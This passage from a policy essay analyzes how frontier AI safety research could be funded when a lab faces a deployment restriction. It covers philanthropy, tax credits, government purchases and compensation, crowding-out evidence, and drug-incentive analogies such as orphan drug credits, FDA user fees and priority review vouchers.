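Much of the future charitable money depends on the labs' financial success. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). His projection covers giving to every cause, and it assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public. Anthropic did so in November. Stan points out that relying on this money makes independent scrutiny of the labs depend on their valuations.

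That dependence makes philanthropy poor insurance against a severe restriction. If investors halve a lab's value because they expect it to lose sales for years, the shares that its founders and employees plan to donate also lose half their value. The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem because its main asset is its stake in OpenAI, which was about 26 percent after the company restructured in October 2025. Donors could reduce the risk by selling some shares early and investing the money elsewhere.

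Government budgets don't depend on the labs in this way, but they change slowly. Congress settled the US center's fiscal year 2026 budget months late, and the administration made its 2027 request before the government restricted any model. A restriction could end before lawmakers approve any money to offset it.

### What outsiders cannot replace

Outside researchers can develop tests, work on theory, and study the inner workings of open-weight models without a lab's help. They can also publish results that a lab might prefer to keep private. If a lab stopped funding this kind of research, a grant to a university could replace at least part of it.

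However, outsiders often can't download the most dangerous models, and paying Redwood's staff with public money wouldn't give them access to an unreleased one. Redwood could investigate OpenAI's agents because OpenAI brought it in, but the British institute could not test Anthropic's latest model in September because Anthropic declined. A government could solve this at little cost to itself by requiring access as a condition of release.

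The safeguards in a lab's own products are harder to replace with public money. Outsiders can invent a better filter for cyberattack requests, but the lab has to connect it to the model, pay to run it on every conversation and fix it when users find a way around it. The same is true of tools for monitoring AI agents inside the lab. If a restriction led Anthropic to lay off the people who do this work, a larger budget for the British institute would not protect Anthropic's customers or the public from the resulting gaps.

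If laid-off researchers take jobs outside the lab, grants could preserve some of their work. But they would lose access to the lab's systems, and governments usually pay far less than labs do.

### Tax breaks for research

Labs receive public support for research through the tax system, although much of it is hard to see in budgets. Since 2025, companies in the United States have again been able to deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they spend the money, instead of spreading the deduction over five years as the previous rule required. At a 21 percent tax rate, $100 million of research now saves a profitable company $21 million in the first year, compared with $2.1 million before. The total deduction is the same under both rules, but getting it sooner leaves the company with more cash.

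The United States also gives a tax credit for research, which reduces the tax bill directly. In one common version, before other adjustments, it equals

0.14 × (Q − 0.5 × A)

Q is this year's qualifying research cost, including wages and rented computing power, and A is the average for the previous three years. A lab with $10 billion of qualifying costs this year and a previous average of $4 billion gets a credit of 0.14 × $8 billion, or $1.12 billion. If a restriction reduces the lab's sales and leads it to cut research by $1 billion, the credit shrinks by $140 million.

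Neither tax break favors safety. A lab that moves a researcher from detecting deception in models to making them more capable keeps the same deduction and the same credit. The credit may slightly favor capability research, because it excludes routine quality testing and research done after commercial production begins. Some of labs' safety testing and monitoring probably falls under those exclusions.

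Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen reviewed studies of research tax credits in *How Effective Are Fiscal Incentives for R&D?* (2000) and concluded that a dollar of credit leads to about a dollar of extra research. If safety work gets 6 percent of that extra research, the same as its share of Anthropic's research compute in July, a dollar of credit adds only about 6 cents of safety work. A company with no tax to pay has to save its credit for a later year, so the credit would do little for a lab that a long restriction had pushed into losses. Britain pays some loss-making companies their research credit in cash, which would help such a lab more.

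### Government purchases and compensation

A government can support a restricted lab by buying a model it bars the lab from selling to others. In late June 2026, for instance, US officials allowed some government agencies to use Mythos 5 while Fable 5 was still off the market. But federal contracts have been small compared with the labs' sales. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, less than two days of Anthropic's revenue at its May 2026 rate. A month later OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1.

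Government purchases also carry political risk. The Pentagon was an important customer of Anthropic and also tried to cut the company off. If sales to the government replaced lost private sales, a lab would find it harder to refuse uses it considered unsafe. Unless the contract specified safety work, the lab could spend the money on anything.

There is no public record of a government compensating a frontier lab for a deployment restriction. US law makes compensation unlikely. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts rarely treat a limit on sales as a taking. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), the government revoked a company's permits to import assault rifles that the company had already contracted to buy. The appeals court ruled that the company had no right to compensation, because its ability to import and sell the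 rifles had always depended on government permission. Under the main law for challenging federal agencies' decisions, courts can cancel an order but cannot award damages for it.

Legislatures can choose to pay anyway. Britain compensated owners and dealers when it banned most handguns in 1997, and Congress helped American carriers pay to remove Huawei's equipment. That money went to the carriers, not to Huawei, whose products Congress considered a threat.

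Compensating a lab could weaken its incentive to make a model safe. In the earlier model of a release gate, a lab whose release is worth V spends k × ln(V/k) on safety, where k measures how hard the test is to pass. If the government pays the lab C whenever a model fails, passing is worth only V − C more than failing, and the best amount to spend becomes

s = k × ln((V − C)/k)

With V at $2 billion and k at $100 million, the lab spends about $300 million without compensation. Promising it $1 billion if the model fails reduces that to $230 million, and full compensation reduces it to zero. Payment for a fixed-length review would not have this effect, because the lab can't shorten the review by doing less safety work. Officials could also pay for safety work directly, whether or not the model passes.

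### Crowding out

Crowding out is a fall in private spending caused by public spending on the same purpose. If a government pays for $100 million of safety work and labs respond by cutting $100 million of their own, total spending doesn't change. Economists measure crowding out with equations such as

private spending = a + b × public spending + other factors

The coefficient b is the change in private spending for each additional dollar of public spending. If b is −1, private spending falls by a dollar for every public dollar, so total spending stays the same. If b is −0.5, each public dollar adds only 50 cents to the total. If b is above zero, public money leads companies to spend more.

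Estimating b is difficult because governments tend to fund promising fields, which also attract private money. The two kinds of spending can then rise together even if public money doesn't increase private spending. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000). Of the 33 sets of results, 11 indicated that public money mainly replaced private money. These included 9 of the 19 for companies or smaller units, but only 2 of the 14 for whole industries or countries. They considered the overall evidence ambivalent and criticized many of the studies for not specifying what experiment they were meant to approximate.

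Two studies of the same kind of US grant program for small companies show how much the method matters. Scott Wallsten (2000) accounted for more active companies winning more grants, and found that the grants replaced the companies' own research spending dollar for dollar. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) compared companies that the Energy Department had ranked just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. These companies were similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the money. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10 to 19 percent and increased its patents and revenue. Later grants of about $1 million did much less.

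Howell's results don't directly contradict Wallsten's, because she measured venture capital and patents rather than research spending. She also found that the grants helped most when companies had trouble raising money elsewhere. A lab with $200 billion in reserves is very different from a small company trying to pay for its first prototype, so a grant to Anthropic would be more likely to replace money it would have spent anyway, unless the grant paid for work the company had no plans to do.

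In *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat studied public funding for outside research from the US National Institutes of Health. Committees score applications by scientific field, but separate institutes with their own budgets fund them by disease. Equally good applications can therefore get different results, and some areas of research receive extra money largely by luck. The study found that an extra $10 million led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

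That result suggests outside research can help companies innovate, and labs might similarly adopt safety methods that universities develop with public money. The result doesn't show whether the companies spent more or less of their own money on research. A lab that could use a good public test might cut the team building its own, which would reduce its safety spending without making its models less safe.

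*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, used changes in military research budgets to measure how public funding affects private research spending. These budgets usually respond to wars and politics more than to an industry's commercial prospects. A 10 percent increase in government-funded research at companies led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in the research that companies funded themselves. This is good evidence that public funding doesn't crowd out private funding in general, but the finding may not extend to long-term safety research, which has few customers, because the defense industry expects the government to buy what it develops.

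Public money can also crowd out private work by making researchers more expensive. Austan Goolsbee found in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) that government R&D spending raised scientists' pay, which meant standard estimates of its benefits might be 30 to 50 percent too high. Few people have done safety research on frontier models. If a charity doubled its grants within a year, part of the money would probably go to higher salaries, and some of the researchers it funded would come from the labs' own safety teams.

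Nobody has measured crowding out in AI safety. OpenAI presents its contribution to the Alignment Project as an addition to its internal work, but outsiders can't tell whether it would otherwise have spent the £5.6 million on its own researchers. The project's organizers could measure the grants' effect on outside researchers by following applicants who narrowly won or lost, as Howell did. Measuring the effect on labs would require several years of comparable safety budgets, which the labs don't publish.

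### Lessons from drug incentives

Drug regulators face a similar problem, since companies have little reason to develop some treatments the public needs. Congress has tried several remedies that could be adapted to safety work.

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 encourages companies to develop drugs for diseases that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. It originally gave them a tax credit for half the cost of human trials, which Congress later cut to a quarter. Once the FDA approves a company's drug for one of these diseases, it also won't approve the same drug from a competitor for that disease for seven years.

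Wesley Yin's *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2008) compared trials for rare diseases with trials for other diseases before and after the law. The law led to a lasting increase in new trials for the more common of the rare diseases, but only a temporary increase for the rarest. The incentive worked best where companies could also expect reasonable sales, which is consistent with the drug studies linking research to expected revenue.

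An AI version could be a tax credit for safety research. Suppose a lab spends $1.2 billion a year on this research, and a 25 percent credit leads it to spend 10 percent more. The government would pay $330 million for $120 million of additional safety work, because the credit would also cover the lab's existing spending. If the credit covered only spending above the old level, the same increase would cost the government $30 million. Yin's results suggest that labs would respond mostly by doing safety work that also helps sales, such as making models more reliable, and less by studying dangers that customers don't pay to prevent.

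Labs could exploit the credit by describing some of their capability research as safety work. Similarly, Yin found in a later paper that drug companies had responded to the Orphan Drug Act partly by developing drugs for narrow subtypes of common diseases. If the credit covered only spending above a past level, labs could first lower that level by postponing some safety work. Exclusivity would be even harder to adapt. A government could let the first lab to meet a safety standard sell a certain kind of model without competition for a few months, but that would keep rivals' models off the market even if they were safer.

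User fees are a more direct way to pay for review. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA to hire more reviewers, and the agency has agreed to deadlines in return. The fee for a full application was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals under the fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

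AI labs would have good reason to pay such fees. The two estimates of what the June suspension cost Anthropic work out to about $6 million and $13 million a day. At those rates, a fee that covered the US center's entire requested budget of $28 million would pay for itself if it shortened a review by two to five days. But deadlines can lead to worse decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency disputed their data. A lab could exploit a deadline by submitting important evidence late, leaving reviewers little time to question it. An agency that depended on fees from a handful of labs might also hesitate to anger them.

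Congress created priority review vouchers in 2007. A company that wins approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher that shortens the FDA's target for reviewing another drug from ten months to six. The company can use the voucher or sell it. AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015, although most have sold for much less.

In AI, a lab could earn a voucher by publishing a valuable safety method or by giving outside researchers access to an unreleased model. For a lab that lost as much per day as Anthropic did in June, a voucher that cut a review from 30 days to 10 would be worth about $120 million to $260 million. Vouchers would reward safety work without a government payment, but they could rush the review of a very dangerous model. Reviewers who had to finish that model first might spend less time on the others.

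Vouchers have also rewarded work that companies had already done. Novartis received the first one in 2009 for a malaria drug that patients in other countries had used for years. A lab could hold back finished safety research until it needed a faster review, or sell its voucher to a less careful rival. Vouchers may also not lead to much new work. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2020 that the few studies of drug vouchers had found little or no effect on drug development.
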